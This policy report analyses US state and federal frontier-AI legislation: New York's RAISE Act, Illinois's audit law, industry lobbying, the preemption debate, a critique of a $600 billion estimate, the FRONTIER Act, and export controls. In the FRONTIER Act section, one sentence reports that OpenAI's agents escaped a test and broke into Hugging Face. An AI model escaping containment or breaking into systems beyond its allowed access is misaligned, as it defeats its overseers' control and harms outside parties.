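NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also asked for a veto, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. In December, Hochul instead sent legislators a version that replaced their text with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that legislators would amend it. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

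The sponsors saved the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations. Hochul's draft had capped every fine at $1 million, according to The American Prospect, but the final law allows $3 million for repeat violations. New York also set up an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, a power that California's legislators had deliberately withheld from their attorney general.

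Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, had lobbied against the bill, but on the day Hochul signed it, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Advocates were less satisfied. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that the two states' laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

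### Illinois, where two labs backed the audit

Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026. The bill followed the California and New York laws and added an annual audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The state senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5.

This was a big change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 because it thought rules for frontier models should be federal. In Illinois it argued that the bill would help create a national standard focused on the most capable models. If enough large states pass the same law, companies get something close to a single national rule without Congress acting. OpenAI still wanted one rule but no longer objected to states writing it. The bill's requirements were also much lighter than those of SB 1047.

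Schweikert reports that Anthropic was one of four sources of amendments to the bill, along with the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans. The amendments delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028 and set out what they should cover, who could carry them out and how to protect confidential information. They partly addressed an objection from John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, who had said that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

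Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirements. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer can instead follow a future federal regime that covers the same matters, but only if that regime also requires independent audits.

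| Audit clause | California, July 2025 draft | New York, March 2025 draft | Illinois, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2030 | 90 days after enactment | 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Compliance with the law's safety section, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases | Compliance with the framework requirements |
| Outcome | Removed by September 2025 | Removed by June 2025 | Law |

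TechNet's members included both labs, but it kept objecting to the bill after the amendments. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill on similar grounds, according to the NYU Stern Center.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive burden for firms with few or no lawyers. This argument was weak because the audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His concern about startups that adapt the largest open models was stronger, since such a company might count as a frontier developer, although it would have only the lighter duties. He also complained that Illinois had broken with a plan for three states to adopt the same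 framework. OpenAI also wanted uniformity, but evidently didn't think one extra clause would undermine it.

### Do auditors and standards exist?

In its request for a veto, dated 5 June, CCIA (2026) objected only to the audit. It said nobody had established recognised certification, licensing or oversight for AI auditors, so Illinois would be requiring a process without having built the infrastructure for it. Bos had made the same argument for NetChoice and added that companies would face fines of up to $3 million for failing to do something impossible.

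They are right that no professional body has written auditing standards for frontier safety, even though SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The NYU Stern Center, which supports the law, agrees that safety benchmarks remain contested. It wants auditors to improve their methods and the state to publish guidance on what an adequate audit looks like. Until then, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same lab.

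The claim that there are no auditors is less convincing. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the EU's code of practice, which in many cases commits them to using independent evaluators. So some outsiders can examine a frontier model. But auditing whether a company followed its own procedures is a somewhat different job, and an evaluator that already earns money from a lab might not meet Illinois's independence rules. The pool of eligible auditors could be small.

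Supporters of the law reply that companies and auditors have until 2028, and that the law itself will create demand that leads people to train as auditors. New York City's law on hiring software offers some support, since employers that posted audits found auditors before the field had agreed on standards. But those audits involved calculating selection rates, which is far easier than inspecting an AI lab.

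The other reply is that the auditor only checks whether a lab kept its promises, not whether the model is safe. In the earlier example, the lab promised in its framework to run a biological weapons test before every release. An auditor would ask for the test results and compare their dates with the release date. This takes access and some technical knowledge but no general theory of AI safety. Bos argued that auditors couldn't assess an "unreasonable" risk when the bill didn't define the word. That would have been a strong objection to New York's first draft, but it is much weaker against an audit of a company's own commitments.

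The modest design creates a problem that CCIA and NetChoice didn't raise. The NYU Stern Center quotes a typical commitment from existing frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor can find a company in breach of that. Only labs that make precise promises risk a fine and an embarrassing public report, so the audit could push companies toward vagueness. The centre recommends that states set minimum standards for the frameworks, which would take them back toward the rules that led to SB 1047's defeat.

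CCIA and NetChoice proposed that Illinois study audits before requiring anything. CCIA wanted the state to find out whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would use, how to keep them consistent, and whether they should need a licence. It cited the example of Virginia, which has told a state agency to study whether independent bodies could verify AI systems. This went further than the associations' arguments in 2023, because it suggested they might accept audits if the study went well. But Bos wanted audits to wait until the "necessary foundational elements" were in place, and set no deadline for that. BSA opposed California's draft even though it set a date, 2030.

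### Two letters with the same paragraph

CCIA's and NetChoice's Illinois filings, sent ten days apart, have almost the same central passages. Both groups wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for the kind of audit the bill requires, and both then listed certification standards, licensing structures and oversight mechanisms, in that order, as missing. CCIA's version puts "currently" in a different place and omits "safety" before "compliance audits". Both groups also introduced themselves with nearly the same sentence about supporting thoughtful AI governance.

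The two associations must have worked from a common draft. NetChoice filed first, but a member company or another association could have written the passage and supplied it to both. Google and Meta belong to both groups. Sharing text is common in lobbying and doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does mean that Governor JB Pritzker received the same assessment of the auditing market twice rather than two independent ones.

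The rest of Bos's filing differs from CCIA's letter. She also criticised the bill's definitions, including one of child safety risk that covered emotional distress, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. She warned that investors and researchers would leave Illinois. Neither the ban nor the child safety definition appears in Morrison Foerster's summary of the law as signed, so legislators may have removed them or Bos may have been describing an earlier text.

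In its letter to Pritzker, CCIA said Illinois should follow the approach "recently adopted in Virginia and Connecticut" and linked to the text of Connecticut's SB 5, although it had opposed that broad AI law at a hearing in March 2026. On 7 May, four weeks before the Illinois letter, CCIA had also asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but Lamont signed it.

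In May, CCIA thought SB 5 would fragment regulation. In June, when the alternative was a compulsory audit, it recommended the law to Pritzker as a precedent. It didn't tell him that it had tried to stop the law, and it described Virginia's study in detail but gave no details of Connecticut's. The two positions could be consistent, because SB 5 covers a lot of ground and CCIA could dislike the law as a whole while approving of its cautious approach to verifying AI systems.

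### How far the opposition had narrowed

Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The table sets the positions on that bill beside those on the two California bills.

| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Opposed, naming no amendments that would satisfy it | Oppose unless amended | Asked for a veto over the audit alone |
| TechNet | Asked for a veto | Oppose unless amended | Objected to the audit |
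| NetChoice | Asked for a veto | Not listed | Opposed; at the least, remove the audit |
| Chamber of Progress | Asked for a veto | Opposed | Opposed, calling the audit premature |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not listed | Supported |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Supported | Supported |

In 2024 the coalition against SB 1047 said that no amendment could fix a bill that regulated models instead of their uses. In 2026 CCIA asked for a veto of another bill that regulates models, but objected only to who would check compliance. It did not object to the published frameworks, the 72-hour incident reports or the whistleblower protections, some of which it had contested in California in 2025.

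The associations' positions changed less than this suggests, because the bills came closer to what they wanted. SB 315 has none of SB 1047's shutdown duties, cloud customer checks or liability for a catastrophe. California's law already required the large labs to meet most of SB 315's requirements, so complying in another state would cost them little. The clause the associations still opposed was the audit requirement, the only large new expense.

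Opposition did not narrow everywhere. BSA opposed SB 53 in 2025, repeating the earlier objection that it regulated models rather than high-risk uses. CCIA criticised both SB 53 and the RAISE Act for concentrating on large developers, a feature of all three states' laws. A veto in Illinois would have blocked the frameworks and incident reports as well as the audit, regardless of which part CCIA disliked.

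The first audits are due in 2028, unless Congress overrides the state audit laws with a law such as the FRONTIER Act, a House bill whose original text would have barred states from adding their own audit requirements.

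## National standards and the override of state laws, 2025 and 2026

Congress can override state laws on a subject it regulates, which lawyers call preemption. From the spring of 2025, several technology trade associations asked it to preempt state AI laws. The Senate rejected the first attempt by 99 votes to 1, and President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same goal by executive order. In 2026 two members of the House proposed a bill that would impose federal rules on labs, including outside audits, in exchange for limiting states' power to add their own. By November one of the two was rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive.

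### Ceilings and floors

The lab from the earlier example has $3 billion in revenue and has promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons. From 2028, Illinois will require it to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it keeps such promises. Suppose Congress then passes a law that requires an audit every three years.

If the federal law bars states from requiring more than it does, the Illinois rule lapses. The lab is then audited in 2028 and 2031, and if it skips the weapons test in 2029, an auditor may not notice for two years. If the federal law only sets a minimum, Illinois can keep its annual audit, and one thorough audit would probably satisfy both governments in the years when both require one.

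Congress could also override Illinois's audit requirement without imposing any requirements of its own, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. No outsider would then check a lab's promises unless the lab agreed.

Companies dislike federal floors because they let states add their own requirements. New York might require an auditor licensed in New York, while California might want the findings in its own format, and under a floor the lab would have to comply with both. Auditing more often wouldn't solve either problem. Safety and consumer groups dislike federal ceilings, which block stricter state rules, because AI changes faster than Congress legislates, and a ceiling that looks adequate in 2027 could still be in force in 2037.

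### The ten-year moratorium

On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ban on state and local AI regulation as part of that year's budget bill. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and Congress offered no federal rules in their place. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but its rules limit such bills to budgetary matters.

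Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore had to connect the ban on state AI regulation to money. His first version mentioned federal broadband funds only in passing, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. After the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to $500 million in new funding. The think tank thought the revised text was still an outright ban and probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk. Cruz's committee said that the new money was optional and that states could keep general laws on consumer protection, privacy and child safety.

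The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* has 41 entries, including ITI, TechNet, NetChoice, SIIA, CTA and the US Chamber of Commerce. Google and Meta are also on it, as is Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped pay for the campaign against New York's RAISE Act. Many of the others don't build AI, such as the Meat Institute and two landlords' associations, whose members are obvious targets for state rules on tenant-screening software.

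BSA, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but their absence is weak evidence of what they wanted. CCIA published an economic argument for the ban on 27 May, and OpenAI belonged to both BSA and TechNet, which is on the list.

Supporters described the ban differently. In statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, the US Chamber "strongly" supported a ten-year moratorium, and CTA asked senators to preserve it. The National Retail Federation wanted to stop enforcement of existing laws as well as future ones. ITI praised the $500 million for infrastructure and asked for "a predictable national framework". The published extract from its statement does not use the word "moratorium", although ITI urged senators to prioritise the provision that contained one. The wording may reflect doubts among ITI's members, or it may just be tact.

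The best argument for the moratorium came from a group of startup founders, in a letter included in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) for a hearing on 21 May. They said that more than 600 AI bills were pending in the states and that small companies could not keep up with 50 sets of rules. They called the moratorium "an opportunity for a reset" and hoped Congress would then quickly write national standards.

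Removing the state laws first would have left companies with ten years of no rules and little reason to help Congress write any. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, instead wanted Congress to set baseline safeguards and let the states go further.

Opponents in the hearing record include the national associations of attorneys general and state legislatures, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Consumer Reports and EPIC. Encode signed a joint letter with the children's groups Fairplay and Common Sense Media. NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a separate letter from civil-rights and consumer groups, called the ban's scope "sweeping". These groups often want different laws, but the ban threatened all of those laws.

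Anthropic also opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was far too blunt when AI was changing so quickly, and he asked for a national transparency standard instead. Anthropic disagreed with TechNet on this, as it had over California's SB 1047.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Senator Thom Tillis voted to keep it, so even Cruz voted against his own provision. Opposition to the idea was weaker than the vote suggests. A compromise Cruz had reached with Senator Marsha Blackburn had collapsed the night before, and by then supporters had nothing to gain from a losing vote.

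### The executive order and the White House framework

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress. S&P Global (2025) reported that the US Chamber supported either that route or an executive order. The defence bill text released on 7 December did not include preemption. Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

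The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband money not spent on building networks. It required the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make companies alter an AI model's truthful outputs.

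None of this repealed a state law. The task force had to persuade a judge that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

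The most unusual part is the trade commission's theory that complying with a state law can make a company deceptive. If a state made the maker of the warehouse hiring tool adjust its scores until enough women passed, the commission could say that the original scores were truthful and that the adjusted ones deceive the employer. Its draft policy statement of July 2026 suggested that Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law might expose a company to federal liability in this way, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Colorado had replaced its 2024 law two months earlier. The theory assumes that the original scores were accurate, which people complaining about a hiring tool usually dispute.

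NetChoice backed the administration's effort but evidently did not think a policy statement was enough. It still wanted the commission to advise Congress to write a national law.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the framework showed the urgency of American leadership in AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, he also warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". The warning was odd because the framework was meant to reduce regulation.

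### CCIA's $600 billion

The industry's most quoted estimate appeared during the fight over the defence bill. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He suggested that Congress could use the money to send every adult citizen a $2,500 cheque.

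The smaller part of the estimate, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and similar firms over ten years. CCIA's own research had found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive. Wagener assumed that preemption would raise AI use at these firms by 20%, multiplied the two percentages to get a 3% productivity gain, and took 3% of the $1.3 trillion.

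The other $561 billion, or 93.5% of the total, is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year alone. He added up the yearly gains and took 17.3% of the sum, the share of GDP that the federal government has historically collected.

The calculation is seriously flawed because it credits preemption with the whole gain that Penn Wharton forecast from AI. Wagener included that gain in a column headed as GDP with preemption and compared it with the official GDP forecast. This in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if state laws stayed. Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, two months after the Senate voted down the moratorium, so it presumably expected the gain to arrive with state laws in place.

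CCIA responds that state laws would multiply and conflict, causing AI adoption to "slow to a crawl". But the estimate reports a 15% productivity gain among workers already using AI, in a year when states had enacted 131 AI laws. Its section on contracts also assumes that preemption would raise adoption by only 20%.

If preemption also accounted for 20% of the GDP gain, the extra tax would be about $112 billion instead of $561 billion, and the total would be about $151 billion. If the share were 5% in both parts, the total would be about $38 billion. The 20% figure has no source either, so nobody can say which total is closer to the truth.

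The part about contracts also has a smaller error. Raising AI use by 20% produces a 3% gain only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it and usage rises by a fifth, only eight more start, productivity rises by 1.2%, and the saving is about $16 billion instead of $39 billion.

CCIA had published a different number six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

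| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI use thanks to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP credited to preemption | $120 billion every year | $47 billion in 2026, rising to $659 billion in 2035 |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

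The estimate more than doubled even though CCIA had lowered its figure for AI's benefit to each worker. The increase came from a different way of adding up GDP, not from any state action. Both versions count the whole economic gain from AI as a benefit of preemption, and neither subtracts the value of any harm state laws might prevent.

CCIA did choose the lowest of the four forecasts it considered. Conflicting laws do cost money, but the better evidence of this is at a smaller scale. Engine, the startup group, told the House subcommittee that a startup pays $15,000 to $60,000 each time a state adds or amends a privacy law. Crenshaw of the US Chamber cited survey data showing that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. He also pointed to a California privacy rule on algorithms that officials expected to cost businesses over half a billion dollars.

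The California figure, though, is the cost of one strict rule, and it would be just as high if every state had the same rule. Engine's figure is closer to the cost of having many different rules. A national standard removes only the second kind of cost, unless it is also weaker than the state rules it replaces. The associations rarely distinguish between the two costs.

### The Great American AI Act

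On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives its length as 269 pages. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for the override, which would last three years and cover only state laws on the development of AI models.

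The proposed federal rules resembled those of California, New York and Illinois. Labs with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would check the labs, and each violation could cost $1 million. State attorneys general could sue, but the federal government could halt a state's case by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

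The associations' reactions ranged from warm to careful:

- NetChoice applauded "a strong, nationwide bipartisan law" and called the draft a great start, but wanted to change its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing rules, which it thought could expose trade secrets.
- BSA (2026) called it a "credible and substantive" effort.
- TechNet said it should help advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules and mentioned the need to avoid a patchwork of state ones. It did not say whether it supported the text.
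- ITI testified to a Senate committee a week later. Flynn asked Congress to write CAISI into law and give it more money, and the draft would have done the first of these. His written testimony did not ask for preemption.

A little over a week before NetChoice's statement, Bos had cited the shortage of auditors when she asked Illinois legislators to reject SB 315. The same shortage applied to the federal draft, which also required audits, but NetChoice listed them among "some changes" to work on with the sponsors. Unlike the Illinois bill, the federal draft would override state laws, and that seems to have been worth more to NetChoice than the audits would cost its members. BSA made a similar move. It had opposed California's SB 53 partly because the bill regulated models instead of high-risk uses, and the federal draft also regulated models.

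Consumer groups, unions and many safety advocates opposed the draft because of the override. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said in *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026) that the draft would create "a weak and convoluted regulatory state". More than 100 organisations signed Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a June letter to congressional leaders that sets out the fullest argument against the draft.

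The letter criticizes the line between developing AI, which states could no longer regulate, and deploying it, which they could. Suppose a state bars chatbots from walking users through making a biological weapon. That looks like a rule about deployment, but the reliable way to comply is to train the model to refuse. Training is development, so the company can argue in court that federal law overrides the rule. The groups cited an example from California, where critics of a children's chatbot bill said it would force them to change how they trained their models. The groups added that companies wouldn't need to win such cases, because an attorney general with a small budget might not bring one if it meant years of litigation.

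The argument is strong, but it would apply to nearly every product law, since nearly all of them affect how the product is made. A judge could still distinguish a rule on what a chatbot may do from a rule on how to train it. Companies can also comply by filtering outputs, though the groups replied that the labs treat filters as a last line of defence in their own safety frameworks. Readers of the draft also disagreed about which laws it would override. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave the new Illinois audit law in place, while according to the letter, supporters were pitching it as a federal replacement for that law and its counterparts in California and New York.

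Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This is a good reason for a federal law but a poor one for overriding state laws, because a federal minimum that states could exceed would also protect every zip code. The argument also applies poorly to frontier AI, because when Illinois makes a lab prove that it tested a model, people in Ohio who use the same model benefit too.

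Safety groups liked the audits, so they were more divided than consumer groups. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told the Washington Examiner that using independent verifiers was less risky than not using them, but he still wanted states to lead. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because of the override.

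### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the AI safety parts of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The timing helped them because OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, referred to the incident in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

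The bill sorts developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also a published safety framework, an annual compliance audit and registration |
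| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

If the lab with $3 billion in revenue has spent $4 billion on AI development, it is in the middle tier and would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. But the framework it is audited against would have to meet federal minimum requirements, so the lab couldn't protect itself by promising only that it "may" consult outside experts. The bill would also close the gap in the state laws on stolen models by requiring labs to report any theft of their weights, whether or not anyone was hurt.

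A verifier for a very large lab has a harder job than an Illinois auditor because it must decide whether the lab's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. New York's first draft asked auditors for a similar judgment, and TechNet had called this kind of judgment "highly subjective" in Illinois. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 on a full one, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

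In return, no state could impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. In their summary, the sponsors identify the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. States would keep their general laws and their rules on the use of AI, child protection and government purchasing. That addresses much of the complaint in the June letter, because a state rule about chatbots and children would no longer depend on where development ends. The summary gives no end date for the override, which in the June version would have expired after three years.

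The narrower override changed some minds. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying*, in which Rep. Lori Trahan's office quotes nine organisations. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was meaningfully better than the June draft, though important issues remained. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. A gap between the two could matter, since the bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the federal rules on frameworks and verifiers. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also supported the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more reserved.

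No technology trade association is among the nine. In its own statement, TechNet called the June draft a "constructive starting point" and welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation". The statement did not mention audits, which TechNet opposes, or the patchwork of state laws, which TechNet had raised in June. TechNet's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it may have found nothing more specific that all of them would accept. Or it may have disliked the new bargain, with its stricter verification and narrower override, and preferred not to say so to two legislators it still had to work with.

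### What the labs wanted from the states

The two labs that backed the Illinois law had different reasons for working in the states. OpenAI wants the states to share one baseline, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic's head of state and local relations, Cesar Fernandez, said the company wanted legislation that "meaningfully raises the bar", and it has backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. A federal ceiling at roughly the current level would achieve OpenAI's goal of a shared baseline, but it would prevent the states from raising standards further, as Anthropic wants, unless Congress kept raising the ceiling itself.

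In late July more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which no US state could provide. They wanted governments to be able to gain time if AI systems became too powerful to manage safely, but they did not ask for a pause. TechNet had opposed a pause in 2023, arguing that it would only help foreign competitors. An international effort would answer that objection if China took part.

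The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give the Commerce Secretary a small part of this power, over one company at a time and for up to 90 days before a new finding is needed. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would protect labs from improvised federal interventions, somewhat as preemption would protect them from state laws.

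### From ceiling to floor

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that changes the override to "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. State laws that protect people more than the bill does would remain in force. She has not released the full text. The next House, which meets in January 2027, will have a Democratic majority.

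| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Federal rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general, with some exceptions | 10 years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Frameworks, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date in the summary | The same, plus verifiers for the largest labs and emergency orders |
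| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | Only laws less protective than the bill | Not yet published | Not yet published |

In 2025, the associations that backed the moratorium wanted to eliminate state AI laws and offered nothing in return. About every six months since then, they have been offered a worse deal, with each proposal overriding less state law than the one before.

For the lab in the example, a federal floor might change less than the associations fear. The Illinois law accepts an equivalent federal regime in place of its own, so the lab might need only one audit a year even if the state law survived. The larger problem is uncertainty about what other states will add. A state could, for example, extend the duties of very large labs to smaller ones or give auditors stricter instructions, and the lab would have to comply.

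CCIA has not said publicly whether it would accept a floor. Ahead of a 1 December panel on preemption where Schruers was due to speak, Broadband Breakfast listed that among the questions to watch, along with what the industry would give up for an override. NetChoice said in June that it could work with a bill containing audits it disliked, as long as the bill created a single federal standard. The November outline keeps the state laws, so if it also keeps the audits, NetChoice would get the audits without the single standard it applauded.

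## Export controls on AI chips, software and models

Since 2018, the trade associations have asked the US government to keep export controls to a minimum and to impose them jointly with allies. Companies that sell chips abroad worry about American rules that their foreign rivals don't have to follow. They don't face a patchwork of state laws, because US states can't restrict exports. The associations' members have disagreed publicly, with Nvidia wanting looser controls and Anthropic tighter ones.

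### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled items and the destinations for which each one needs a licence. BIS can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Exporters can see from its published policy whether to expect a refusal or a case-by-case review.

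Some rules depend on the buyer, so exporters need a licence to sell even ordinary items to a company on BIS's Entity List, such as Huawei. Other rules depend on what the buyer will do with the item. An engineer who shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in California has also made an export, called a deemed export.

The US can impose controls alone or agree on them with other countries. The main agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members, including Russia but not China, draw up a common control list by consensus. Reaching agreement is slow, but without it a buyer can go to a supplier in another country.

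Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to rent to a Chinese AI firm. In mid-2026 an exporter could generally ship them without a licence, because Malaysia was not a restricted destination. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* explains that a licence requirement based on the buyer's headquarters was still in force, so the Chinese firm could not have bought the chips as easily for a Malaysian site of its own. It could rent them, however, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

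### The 2018 consultation

In November 2018 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how to identify "emerging technologies" essential to national security, which the new Export Control Reform Act required it to find and control. Its list of categories included AI, biotechnology and advanced computing. The exercise could lead to export controls, limits on sharing technology with foreign staff, and compulsory filings for foreign investors, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018).

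The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2019) replied with 16 numbered requests. It asked BIS to explain, for each technology, which weapon or military use the control would address and why the control would work. It also asked BIS to wait for allies to agree before imposing a control, and to drop within three years any control that allies had not accepted. American companies had only about half the world chip market, so SIA expected a US-only control to restrain them while foreign companies kept selling.

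SIA also proposed a definition under which a technology would count as emerging only if nobody abroad had it or was developing it. SIA wrote that it had taken every element of the definition from the Act and BIS's notice, but the Act only told officials to consider foreign development, whereas SIA's definition made it disqualifying. Almost no AI would have qualified, because other countries, including China, were already working on nearly every kind.

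The Internet Association's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) opposed any control without a clear path to agreement by every Wassenaar country, a condition that would have given Russia a veto. The association, whose members included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, said that common AI techniques such as language processing and object recognition "cannot and should not be restricted", because companies around the world already used them. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, called AI a general-purpose technology with uses in nearly every part of the economy. The civil-liberties group CDT (2019) cited a think tank's point that language processing dates back to the 1950s.

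These were good reasons not to control "AI" as a category, but they are of little help in deciding whether a particular model or chip deserves control. To find out, the Internet Association suggested that BIS let some exports go ahead without a licence if companies reported them, and use the data to design narrower rules. On the other side, CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, warned in its *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) of substantial risks if democratic countries lost their lead in AI.

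SIA and the Internet Association both cited US export controls on satellites as a warning. In the late 1990s the US tightened its controls on commercial satellites and moved them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons. European manufacturers later advertised satellites as "ITAR-free". However, TechNet's undated *Federal Policy Agenda* lists ITAR among the export restrictions that "should apply to AI". The endorsement is one sentence long and names no product, so it is hard to tell whether TechNet meant more than AI built into weapons.

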